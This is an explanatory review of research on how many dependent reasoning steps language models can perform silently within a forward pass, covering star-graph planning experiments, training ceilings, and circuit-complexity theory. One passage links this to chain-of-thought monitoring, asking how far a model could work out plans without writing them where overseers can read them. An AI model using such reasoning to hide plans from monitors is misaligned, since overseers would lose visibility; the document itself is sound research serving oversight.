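# Depth limits on latent reasoning in language models: whether they hold beyond graph planning, and what evidence would show it

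## What a depth limit on latent reasoning is

Large language models answer some questions immediately and others only after writing out intermediate work, called a chain of thought (CoT). Latent reasoning is multi-step computation inside the network, with no intermediate step written out. A depth limit on latent reasoning is a bound on how many of these steps a model can perform when each depends on the result of the one before.

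Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found a limit of this kind in one task, planning a path through a graph. The best models they tested failed beyond roughly five to eight steps. Graph planning is a narrow and rather artificial task, though, and they left open whether the same holds in other kinds of reasoning, such as arithmetic, code or factual questions. The answer depends partly on what "limit" means, because the word covers several things.

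### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information into each position from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. The final layer's output at the last position gives a probability for every possible next token. One run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass, and a standard model uses the same stack of layers for each pass, however hard the question is.

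Within a forward pass, each layer can use what lower layers computed, at its own position or at earlier ones, but layer 10 cannot use anything computed at layer 30. A longer prompt does not change this, because it adds positions but no layers. Higher layers' results can reach lower layers only through the tokens the model writes, which the software appends to the text and the next forward pass takes in at the bottom of the stack. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) base their argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* on the fact that a transformer can perform a vast number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence unless it writes tokens.

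Some newer designs loosen the rule. In a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token, so the block's output can return to its input without being written out as text. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can repeat its block to arbitrary depth. The researcher Sebastian Raschka gives a more limited example, the open model Nanbeige 4.2, whose 22 layers run twice and so act like 44. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, relays a report that OpenAI loops part of its Astra model, along with the company's reply that it has kept the looping limited. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation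 "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka argues that looping does not by itself suppress the written chain of thought. That seems right, but looping does change how much computation the model can do between one token and the next. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth of that computation is greater than the layer count suggests but still finite.

### What a latent step is

Consider a puzzle of four lines:

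```
q = 5
t = 8
m = q
w = m
```

Finding the value of `w` takes three lookups: `w` is `m`, `m` is `q`, and `q` is 5. The second line is irrelevant. Each lookup after the first needs the previous result. Starting from the top and carrying the 5 down follows the same chain in reverse. If the model must answer immediately, it has to do all three lookups within one forward pass. They are then latent steps, which are operations that need the previous result and that the model does not write out. In factual questions, such a step is usually called a hop. Naming the capital of the country where a certain novelist was born takes two hops.

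If the model can write out its steps, it first writes "w is m", which takes one lookup. The next forward pass reads `m` from that text and looks it up, and a later pass finds the 5. Each pass does at most one step, so the chain could be much longer without making any single pass harder.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer network to answer puzzles of this type immediately. Each puzzle had 17 lines, with a chain of one to four assignments and many distractors. The network reached over 99.9% accuracy. When they traced how the number moved along the chain, they found that the parts handling the first link were mainly in layers 6 and 7, those handling later links were in layers 7 to 9, and those delivering the answer were in layer 11. This order is what one would expect if results can pass only from lower layers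 to higher ones.

A latent step is a unit of what the task requires, not a layer of the network, and the number of layers it takes depends on the method. For example, a network can join links in pairs, so that one layer computes where two links lead, the next where four lead, and so on. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves such doubling for one kind of search.

### Three limits under one name

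A model that solves three-link puzzles but fails at six may have reached one of three limits. It may have too few layers to handle six links with any weights. The representational limit is the greatest depth that a given network could handle with any setting of its weights. Or suitable weights may exist, but training may have missed them. The discovery ceiling is the greatest depth at which training on final answers alone produces a working method. Or the model may have learned a sound method on short chains that breaks down on long ones. The execution ceiling, which Xu and colleagues call the generalization ceiling, is the greatest depth at which a method already learned still works.

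Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a representational limit, which holds however the network is trained. The task is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. A two-layer network can do this with a size that barely grows as the text gets longer. A one-layer network can do it only if its size (attention heads times width times bits of precision) grows in proportion to the length of the text.

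In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the same three researchers also trained networks on a chained version of the task, which requires repeating the lookup *k* times. Every network trained on chains of all lengths from 0 to 16. Four layers handled about 4 lookups, five layers handled 8, and six handled 16. The four-layer network had easy cases to learn from and was tested only on lengths it had trained on, so neither a discovery ceiling nor an execution ceiling explains very well why it stopped at about 4. This is an inference, since deeper networks may also be easier to train. But the pattern roughly follows the number of layers that the researchers' own construction needs, which is log₂ *k*, rounded down, plus 2.

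The best example of the discovery ceiling is the smallest network of Xu and colleagues, which has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters. Its task was to look at several equal branches running out from a centre and name the first node on the branch that leads to a given endpoint. They first trained it on final answers alone, one depth at a time. It was perfect at three steps on graphs with up to five branches, but it never did better than guessing at four, even when given 32 layers. They then trained the same small network to write out the whole path, and removed the written steps a few at a time. It could now solve six steps on graphs with two branches without writing any of them. Weights that solve four steps on these graphs therefore evidently exist, but training on answers alone had failed to find them. This has been shown only for two branches, because the gradual method also failed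 at four steps with three or more, where the network may have been too small.

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) reported an execution ceiling in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer networks to find paths in graphs and controlled how many steps ahead the networks had to search. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also search 13 and 14 steps ahead, but no further. A network with the same architecture, trained on searches of up to 20 steps, was nearly perfect at all of those depths. The architecture and training procedure could therefore produce a network that searches 20 steps ahead, but the method the first network learned stopped working after 14.

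Different changes raise different limits. Adding layers raises a representational limit but may not raise a discovery ceiling, which a better mix of training problems can raise. The ceilings also don't come in a fixed order. Xu and colleagues found that models that had learned a method on five-step graphs could score above chance on some eight-step graphs, even though they had learned nothing from direct training on six-step graphs. An outsider who tests a finished commercial model without knowing its training data can see that it fails at some depth, but not which limit caused the failure.

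### How a score can mislead

A test measures how many steps a model can reason through only if the model can't use a shortcut, meaning a way to the right answer that skips the steps the task was meant to require. The network that Wu and colleagues trained on variable puzzles found one. For a long stretch of training it scored 56%, up from about 12% at the start, mostly by naming the number on the first or second line instead of following the chain of variables. This worked better on long chains than on short ones, because the program generator tended to place the number at the end of a long chain near the top of the page. A plot of accuracy against depth at that stage would have made the network look better at deeper problems. The finished network had learned to follow the chain, but it still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line.

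*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, collects similar cases from less artificial material. In factual questions, a model may link the first and last items of a chain directly, because they often occur together, without working out the item between them. The survey cites one study in which performance dropped by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed such direct links. It also cites models that treated every arithmetic operation as if order did not matter, which worked on fixed templates but failed when the premises came in random order.

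Memorization can produce the same illusion if test items also appear in the training data. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the node labels and removing any training graph that matched a test graph. The precaution was necessary because their small network memorized its training graphs when it failed to find a method, and only its chance-level score on new graphs revealed this. They also left out two-step graphs, where the answer is just the node next to the target.

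The opposite error is to blame depth for a failure that the test caused. A direct-answer test makes the model reply without a chain of thought, which is unnatural for a model that normally reasons in writing. On the graph task, GPT-5.4 reached five steps with a bare instruction and seven with three solved examples in the prompt, using the same weights. Qwen 2.5-7B couldn't be scored this way before further training, because it kept writing out its reasoning against instructions. A low score on such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

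Both errors can distort comparisons between domains, because each is more likely in some domains than in others. A model may answer questions about well-known people from memory, while a list of numbered edges may leave it unsure what the task is. The measured ceilings could therefore differ between two domains even if the underlying ability were the same.

### One number, several, or none

Take one model and one test format, and for each domain find the greatest depth at which the model still does better than guessing without writing anything. "Better than guessing" needs a common scale, since a guess succeeds half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. Skill is accuracy rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. If accuracy is *a* and the chance rate is *c*, then

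skill = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

A single depth limit might apply in every domain, so that a model that fails at seven steps in graphs also fails at about seven in arithmetic, code and facts. A step would then have to take about the same amount of computation in every domain, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Chains of lookups can be joined in pairs, as described above, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if widely believed conjectures are true, some other problems, including certain kinds of planning, cannot be compressed into shallow computations. Alternatively, each domain might have its own limit, set by how much computation its steps take and by what the model happened to learn from its training data.

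The remaining possibility is that there is no ceiling in the range that matters, and accuracy declines gradually with depth. If every step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, a model would get through five steps 59% of the time, eight steps 43% and twenty steps 12%. The "limit" would then depend on the accuracy threshold the tester chose. GPT-5.4's results without examples partly fit this pattern. Its average skill fell from 0.96 at three steps to 0.86, 0.46 and 0.19 at four, five and six. Xu and colleagues count six as a failure because the model did not pass their strict significance test for any one number of branches, with 100 graphs each. But it beat guessing for all five numbers of branches, with a combined total of about 207 right answers in 500, where guessing would give about 138. Luck is unlikely to explain that difference, so the limit of five in this condition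 depends partly on the size of the test. By contrast, the models they trained on the task drop from near-perfect to chance when the training depth increases by a single step. A discovery ceiling may well be abrupt even if the accuracy of a finished model declines gradually.

CoT monitoring means reading a model's chain of thought to detect unwanted reasoning or plans. It relies on models having to write down any reasoning that is too long for them to do silently. If a single low limit applied across domains, overseers could extend what they learn from graph puzzles to the plans they worry about. If each domain had its own limit, they would have to measure each one. If performance instead declined gradually with depth, they could only estimate how likely a model is to work out a given plan silently.

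## The graph-planning experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the star graph in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) as a minimal problem that requires a model to look ahead. A star graph has a centre with *k* branches, each a chain of *m* nodes. Xu and colleagues adopted it because *m* controls the problem's depth exactly and they could rule out the shortcuts that undermine most tests of planning.

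### The task

Here is a small example with three branches of three nodes:

```
Graph: 1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 2 9, 6 0, 7 5, 3 6, 5 1, 7 2
Source: 7
Target: 8
```

Each pair of numbers is an edge. The source is the centre, the target is the end of one branch, and the model must name the first node on the way from the source to the target. The answer is 5, because the branch runs 7, 5, 1, 8. The centre's three neighbours (2, 3 and 5) look alike because each has two edges and begins a branch of the same length. The labels and the order of the edges are random. A model that uses only the area around the centre can therefore only guess among the three.

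There are two sensible ways to find the branch. A model can follow all *k* branches outwards in parallel until one reaches the target, or it can work backwards from the target. In the example, 8 is next to 1, 1 is next to 5, and 5 is next to the centre. Working backwards involves only one chain, and Xu and colleagues consider it the most efficient method. They count it as *m* steps, so the example has a depth of three. But getting from 8 to 5 takes only two lookups. The third step is to recognise 5 as a neighbour of the centre, and a network can mark all the centre's neighbours in advance because this needs no earlier result. A depth of *m* is therefore closer to *m* − 1 dependent lookups, so anyone who compares these depths with hops in factual questions should probably subtract one.

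Each training run used a single depth and a single number of branches. Xu and colleagues started every run from the same base model, trained the model only on the correct first node, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and went on to the next depth if the model passed for at least one of these. A model therefore could not learn four-step graphs by building on three-step ones, and had to find the whole method within a single run.

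The results are reported as skill, which is accuracy corrected for guessing. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 graphs right. With two branches, a guesser would get about 50 right, so the model's skill is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. With ten branches, a guesser would get about 10 right, so the model's skill is (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.67. To pass, a model had to do so well that a guesser would match it less than once in 100,000 attempts.

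### How deep the models got

The table shows the greatest depth at which each trained model passed and the numbers of branches for which it passed at that depth. The Qwen models are open models from Alibaba, and the number after the hyphen in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Greatest depth | Branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
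| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Scores drop sharply beyond these greatest depths. Every passing score at these depths lies between 0.96 and 1.00, and every score one step deeper lies between −0.11 and 0.08. Xu and colleagues explain the drop using the training curves. Each model first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy up to the level of guessing, and then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at that level.

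The small transformer failed in a different way on graphs with ten branches. It did not even learn to name a neighbour of the centre, and it scored slightly below chance. The pretrained models did not have this problem, so scale clearly helped with breadth, but going from a network of 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps of depth. Graph size doesn't explain the limit on depth, because GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in all) but solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 in all).

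Enlarging the small transformer did not help either. Besides adding layers, Xu and colleagues gave it more attention heads (the parts of a layer that each look up information separately) or a greater width. None of these versions got past three steps. The versions with eight heads or four times the width did not learn three-step graphs with five branches, which the original had learned. The extra capacity apparently made the method harder to find in those two versions.

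GPT-5.4 achieved the best result. OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for it, so the researchers tested it by prompting alone, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Three solved examples with the same shape as the test graph took it from five steps to seven. They nearly doubled its average skill at five steps, to 0.82, and more than tripled it at six, to 0.63. It failed at eight steps even with the examples.

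Xu and colleagues treat a depth of seven as a lower bound on GPT-5.4's discovery ceiling, because training did at least as well as prompting in every other model they tested. But the discovery ceilings in the table come from models trained on problems of only one depth. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-5.4 was trained on, and its training data may well have contained path problems of many depths. Seven is how far GPT-5.4 could go with a method it already had and whatever the three examples added.

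### Beyond the training depth

A model that has learned a method at one depth can often use it at others. Xu and colleagues tested the version of each model trained on the hardest graphs it had mastered, without further training, on graphs of three to ten steps. Every version was nearly perfect at depths up to the one it was trained on. A model trained only on five-step graphs could also solve three-step graphs, so it had not simply learned to go back a fixed number of nodes. All except Qwen 2.5-7B also did better than chance on graphs one step deeper than those they were trained on, but their scores fell as the depth increased.

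It is slightly unclear how far this went. The abstract gives eight steps as the limit for the best models. In the results section, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, both trained on five steps, reach three and four steps further, or eight and nine in total. Perhaps the abstract uses the strict pass mark and the results section a looser one, but Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either way, the result is a strong argument that the limit of five comes from difficulty in finding the method, since training on five steps gave GPT-4o weights that partly solve six-step graphs, and direct training on six steps had not found such weights.

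On graphs deeper than those in training, models often named a node that was on the correct branch but too far out. These made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, while models that had never found a method did not make them at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models identify the right branch and then fail to complete the steps. This gives the models too much credit for identifying the branch, because any node they reach by tracing back from the target is on it by definition. But the failure to complete the steps fits well with a model that starts at the target and stops short. Larger models made proportionally fewer of these errors, perhaps because they had learned several methods side by side.

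Xu and colleagues also measured which edges the small transformer attended to at the last position before its answer, and calculated the share of this attention that went to the target's branch. With *k* branches, evenly spread attention would give a share of 1/*k*. At four steps, where the network failed, the shares for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, almost exactly 1/*k*. At three steps, the share was well above 1/*k* for three, four and five branches. With four or five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and the higher layers to edges closer and closer to the centre, as one would expect of a network that works backwards layer by layer.

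With two branches, the share stayed at one half, even though the network solved these graphs perfectly. Xu and colleagues suggest that it follows one branch outwards and chooses the other if the target isn't there. That is possible, but attention only shows where information could have come from. Blocking attention to particular edges would better test whether the answer depends on them.

In the last control, the models had to write out the nodes from the target back to the answer (8, 1, 5 in the example above). The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at 20 steps, the greatest depth in the study. The small transformer also managed 20 steps, except on graphs with ten branches. Evidently the models can read a shuffled list of edges and handle long branches.

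The control is weaker evidence that discovery is the bottleneck, because it changes two things at once. The model sees every intermediate step in training, and it can also read its own written steps when it answers. The second change would also remove an execution ceiling or a representational limit. Better evidence of a discovery problem comes from the models that exceeded their training depth, and from the small transformer that learned six steps when the written steps were removed gradually.

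### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure on star graphs. They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a non-transformer model that reads text through a running internal state. All three chose the right branch no more often than chance.

The difference begins with the output the models had to produce, which for Bachmann and Nagarajan was the whole path from the centre to the target. In standard training, a model sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, so it can find every node after the first with a single lookup. If the path so far is 7, 5, the model only has to find the edge from 5 to 1 and can ignore the target. They called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements. To check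 that the models relied on it, they replaced the first node of the path with a random neighbour of the centre. In nearly all cases, the models then followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

Only the first node still requires looking ahead, and Xu and colleagues ask their models for only that node. The models therefore cannot use the shortcut, but they also get no further help in finding the real method.

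The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Bachmann and Nagarajan include the centre when they count the length of a path, so their length of five is a depth of four for Xu and colleagues. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to their work, gives two branches of this length as an example of the small graphs on which the models failed. The small transformer of 2026 also fails at depth four, and its success at depth three is on shallower graphs. The larger Qwen models and GPT-4o succeed at four and five steps, which does improve on GPT-2 Large, but they are much stronger models and were also trained on a different target.

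Bachmann and Nagarajan also offer an explanation for why the first node is so hard to learn. Suppose a network builds its method from a set of *C* possible operations and needs *l* of them in the right order. If one wrong operation makes the answer useless, an almost correct method gets no more reward than a random one, so the network has to search through all *C*^*l* combinations. With ten possible operations, three steps give 1,000 combinations, four give 10,000 and five give 100,000. Real training does not try combinations one by one, and the proof depends on the assumption that partial success gets no reward. But the argument does predict two results that stand out in the later study. Models find either the whole method or none of it, and each further step is far harder to learn than the last.

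It also shows why training on several depths at once could help so much. A network that has learned the first operation from one-step problems needs to find only one more for two-step problems, and so on. In the example, it would try about ten operations at each stage, so three steps would take about 30 tries instead of 1,000.

The six-layer networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* fit this account. After training on all depths up to 20, they searched 20 steps ahead, so a depth of 20 is not in itself an obstacle for a small transformer. One of the networks trained only on star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches. It scored 1.00 on new star graphs and at least 0.92 on more general graphs at every depth up to 20.

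Differences in training data and attention complicate this comparison, though. The networks trained on 883 million graphs, almost 9,000 times as many as the small transformer of Xu and colleagues. They could also attend to the whole input from every position, whereas an ordinary language model can't attend to later positions. This matters when the edges are in random order, because an edge may come before the one that makes it relevant.

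*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) helps separate these differences. Frydenlund trained ordinary backward-looking transformers with eight layers to output the whole path, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had, and gave each network up to 100 million newly generated graphs. At a fixed graph depth of four, all of them failed, even those trained on graphs with only nine nodes. The same kind of network could learn the task when he mixed the branch lengths, hid some of the earlier nodes during training, or used nodes partway along a branch as targets. Frydenlund argues that these changes work because they let the network learn a shorter piece of the problem first. But none of them kept working as the graphs grew.

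| Study | Training target | Depths in training | Training graphs | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and Nagarajan | whole path | one | 200,000 | none (failed at 4) |
| Xu and colleagues, small transformer | first node | one | 100,000 | 3 |
| Frydenlund, standard training | whole path | one | up to 100 million | none (failed at 4) |
| *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | next node | 1 to 20, mixed evenly | 883 million | 20 |

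The even mixture is important. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also trained a network of the same design, with the same amount of data, on ordinary random graphs, where deep problems occur but become exponentially rarer with each step. That network scored 0.93 at four steps and 0.26 at five, while the one trained on the even mixture handled twenty.

The results are hard to apply to other domains. Commercial models do not learn under the strict conditions of Xu and colleagues, because internet text contains both easy and hard problems in arithmetic, code and other domains. But problems that require many silent steps may be rare in such text, and then mixing easy and hard problems would not be enough for a model to learn to solve them. Xu and colleagues see the star graph as the cleanest case, and acknowledge that real tasks may contain hints that partly get around the problem of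 discovery.

### How firm the ceiling is

It is far from certain that the trained models' depth ceilings are fixed, mainly because of the amount of training data. The small transformer was trained on 100,000 graphs per run, with 500 passes through them. The 32-billion-parameter models were trained on 2,000 graphs in a single pass, and GPT-4o on 100 graphs in ten passes. Xu and colleagues chose these numbers largely because of cost. The claim that scale adds little depth therefore rests on a comparison in which the larger models had far less data. Qwen 2.5-32B got one step further than Qwen 2.5-7B despite having a fifth of the training graphs, and the gap might have been wider with equal data.

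Xu and colleagues accept that more data might raise the depth limit, but they think it unlikely that data alone would remove it. They point to the abruptness of the failures and to the open models, which failed despite having larger training sets than GPT-4o's. The first argument is not very convincing, because if a model gets no reward until it finds a complete method, failure will look abrupt at any budget, even one that is only slightly too small. The second compares different models, so it does not isolate the effect of data. Frydenlund's experiment supports their view better, since his small networks did not reach four steps even with 100 million fresh graphs. Neither study includes a comparable experiment on a large pretrained model.

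Luck in training is another problem. At five steps, Qwen 3-32B had a skill of 0.99 with four and five branches, but near zero with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved five-step graphs with two, three, five and ten branches and failed completely with four. Qwen 3-8B failed at four steps with two branches, the smallest graphs at that depth, and solved all the others. No theory based on depth or breadth would predict this pattern. More likely, each training run has some chance of finding the method, and that chance falls with depth.

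If so, the measured ceiling depends on the number of runs. Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o together succeeded in six of ten runs at five steps and in none of ten at six steps. The chance of success must have fallen a good deal, since a 60% chance per run would produce ten failures only about once in 10,000 times. But if it had fallen to 20%, ten failures would still happen about one time in nine. Xu and colleagues give a single score for each combination of depth and branches. Repeated runs can change the conclusion on this task. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, which kept closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's original set-up, only three of 20 runs succeeded, and he notes that a researcher could easily have seen only the failures.

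GPT-5.4 had to meet a higher pass mark than the Qwen models because it was tested on fewer graphs. Xu and colleagues used 100 graphs per combination for the OpenAI models and 2,048 for the Qwen models. With two branches, a model tested on 100 graphs needs 72 correct answers to pass, which is a skill of 0.44, while a model tested on 2,048 graphs needs a skill of about 0.1. The strict threshold protects against false claims of success, but with only 100 graphs it also hides a good deal of real ability.

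GPT-5.4's results at six steps without examples show how much this matters. The table converts its published skill scores back into correct answers out of 100.

| Branches | Skill | Correct answers | Expected from guessing | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 55 | 50 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 47 | 33 | 55 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 42 | 25 | 46 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 38 | 20 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 25 | 10 | 26 |

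In the tests with five and ten branches, the model missed the pass mark by one answer each time. One more correct answer in either test would have raised its official limit from five steps to six.

Guessing would give an expected 138 correct answers over the five rows, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. GPT-5.4's 207 correct answers are 7.2 standard deviations above that, while the threshold of Xu and colleagues corresponds to about 4.3. They test each number of branches separately, so this combined figure is a rough calculation from their scores, not a result they report. At seven steps, the total is 167, or 3.0 standard deviations above guessing, which is weak evidence of some remaining ability. At eight steps it is 134, slightly below guessing. GPT-5.4's ability therefore fades out between five and eight steps.

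The trained models' ceilings still hold under the same calculation. After training on six-step graphs, GPT-4o got about 132 of 500 right, so there is no sign of hidden partial success. For models trained at a single depth, "ceiling" fairly describes the results with the given data and number of runs.

Depth may not be the only thing that sets the limit. Frydenlund reordered the edges so that those of each branch appeared from the centre outwards, though still mixed with those of other branches. His networks could then learn the task at a fixed depth, under the same training that had failed with a fully random order. The task still took the same number of steps, but each edge now came after the one it continued, which suits a network that can only look back at earlier input.

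Frydenlund also doubts that planning is what makes star graphs hard. In one experiment, the networks first had to write down the first and last node of every branch, in a fixed order. They learned to write the correct first node of a branch but usually could not name its last node, even though they only had to follow a chain to find it. If he is right, the task is more like tracing variables through a program, or linking one fact to the next, than the word "planning" suggests, which would make a similar limit in those domains more plausible. But he also warns against using graph search as a substitute for search in natural data, and his experiment with the order of the edges gives a good reason. Programs and prose rarely look like a shuffled list of meaningless numbers. Their names carry information and related statements are often close together, so a model might manage more steps there,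 or find ways to skip them.

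## What theory says about steps in a single forward pass

Whether arithmetic, code and factual questions have the same limit as graph planning depends partly on how much of each task must be done in sequence. Complexity theory, which studies the time, memory and other resources that problems require, offers a way to compare these tasks. Its results about transformers hold for any setting of the weights, so they concern the representational limit and not what a model learns in training. But almost all of them describe problems whose size grows without bound, so they are hard to apply to a ceiling of about seven steps.

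### Transformers as shallow circuits

A circuit here is a network of simple gates that turn bits (zeros and ones) into other bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists use families of circuits, with one circuit for each length *n*, and study how size and depth grow with *n*.

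TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The gates can have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 and so let the circuit count. NC1 is the class of problems for circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log *n*, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, even if the computer has to work step by step. TC0 lies within NC1, and NC1 lies within P. Most theorists believe the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

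Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0. A layer multiplies, adds and compares numbers at every position. Only attention depends on the length of the prompt, because it adds up contributions from many positions, and majority gates can compute such a sum in a number of levels that does not grow with the prompt. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have only on the order of log *n* digits, where *n* is the length of the prompt.

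A short chain of thought does not remove this limit. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that ten passes through a fixed stack of layers still have a fixed depth, so a model that always writes ten tokens before its answer remains within TC0. To get past the limit, the chain has to get longer as the problem grows, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that it has to grow faster than log *n*.

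### Where tasks from different domains fall

The table places an idealized task from each domain. The last column gives the circuit depth that the task needs as *n* grows.

| Task | Domain it resembles | Class | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | arithmetic | TC0 | constant |
| Composing *n* permutations of five objects | tracking variables in code | NC1 | proportional to log *n* |
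| Following *n* relations among a fixed set of people | factual questions | within NC1 | at most proportional to log *n* |
| Deciding whether a path joins two nodes in a graph of *n* nodes | planning | between NC1 and P | proportional to log *n*, with majority gates |
| Evaluating any circuit, or running any program for *n* steps | code | P | more than any power of log *n*, if standard conjectures hold |

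Multiplication takes many steps on paper, but few of them depend on earlier ones. The school method produces one row for each digit of the second number, and a circuit can produce all the rows at once. Majority gates can then add the rows in a constant number of levels, even though carrying looks sequential.

Composing permutations is harder. An example is tracking five cups in a row through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. The order of the instructions matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. The problem can be split into stages that each require only counting when there are four cups, but not when there are five. If constant-depth circuits could solve the five-cup problem for lists of any length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

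A general program is harder still, because each result can feed into many later ones in any pattern. Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a transformer whose depth grew with log *n* could not evaluate every circuit, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Code therefore includes problems of very different difficulty. A program that only passes one value from variable to variable is a chain of lookups, while a simulation may have no shortcut.

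These classes concern the hardest inputs, whereas a test measures average accuracy. He et al. therefore study the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution. This can be close to 100% even if no shallow circuit solves every case. For example, in random graphs with many edges, almost any two nodes have a path between them, so a model that always answered "yes" when asked whether a path exists would do well.

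Permutations of five objects are the opposite extreme. He and colleagues use the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce, and the best accuracy of a shallow circuit falls to one in 60, the rate of guessing, as the sequence gets longer. One reason is that a hard sequence can be made to look just like an easy one. Inserting a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbours, then merging each with the item beside it, makes the items look random without changing the overall result. The drop to guessing depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, and the length at which it happens depends on the size and depth of the network.

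### Why a benchmark has no complexity class

A complexity class describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input. A benchmark has a fixed number of questions of limited length, so there is no such growth. A circuit that stored the answers would solve the whole benchmark in a few levels of gates.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) labels two sets of mathematics problems P-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest in P, but describes the labels as heuristic. One of these sets, GSM8K, consists of school word problems that take two to eight steps. Only an infinite family of such problems could have a complexity class, and the class would depend on how the set was extended to longer problems. If the longer problems only added and subtracted more numbers, the family would be in TC0.

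The same applies to star graphs. Following a chain of arbitrary length to its end may be beyond TC0, but following exactly seven links is within it, because seven is a constant. Circuit classes therefore cannot explain why a model fails at eight steps but not at six.

### Eight steps in three rounds

Even for problems that do grow, the required depth can rise far more slowly than the number of steps if links can be joined in pairs. Suppose nine nodes, *a* to *i*, form a chain in which each node points to the next and the last points to itself. Getting from *a* to *i* one link at a time takes eight steps. A computer could instead update all the pointers at once in each round, making every node point to wherever its current target points.

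| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
| Round 1 | c | d | e | f | g | h | i | i |
| Round 2 | e | f | g | h | i | i | i | i |
| Round 3 | i | i | i | i | i | i | i | i |

At the start, *a* points one step ahead. It points two steps ahead after one round, four after two rounds, and eight after three. This method, called pointer doubling, uses 24 lookups instead of eight, but only three have to happen one after the other.

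Pointer doubling suits transformers well, because attention lets every position do a lookup in the same layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* gives a construction for the repeated-lookup task that uses ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers for *k* lookups, so eight lookups need five layers, a thousand need 11 and a million need 21. Training can also find a similar method. In the paper's trained networks, the attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers that the construction uses.

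A network can combine permutations in the same way, joining eight of them in pairs to get four, then two, then one. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5 layers are enough for *n* permutations, and for any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input. With 32 layers, this guarantees success on sequences of length up to 64. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107, but that leaves out the rounding in their formula.

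They also trained networks with six to 24 layers to compose permutations of five objects, and measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. According to the line they fitted to the results, six layers handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. Width helped much less. At six layers, increasing the width eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, raised the length from about nine permutations to about 30.

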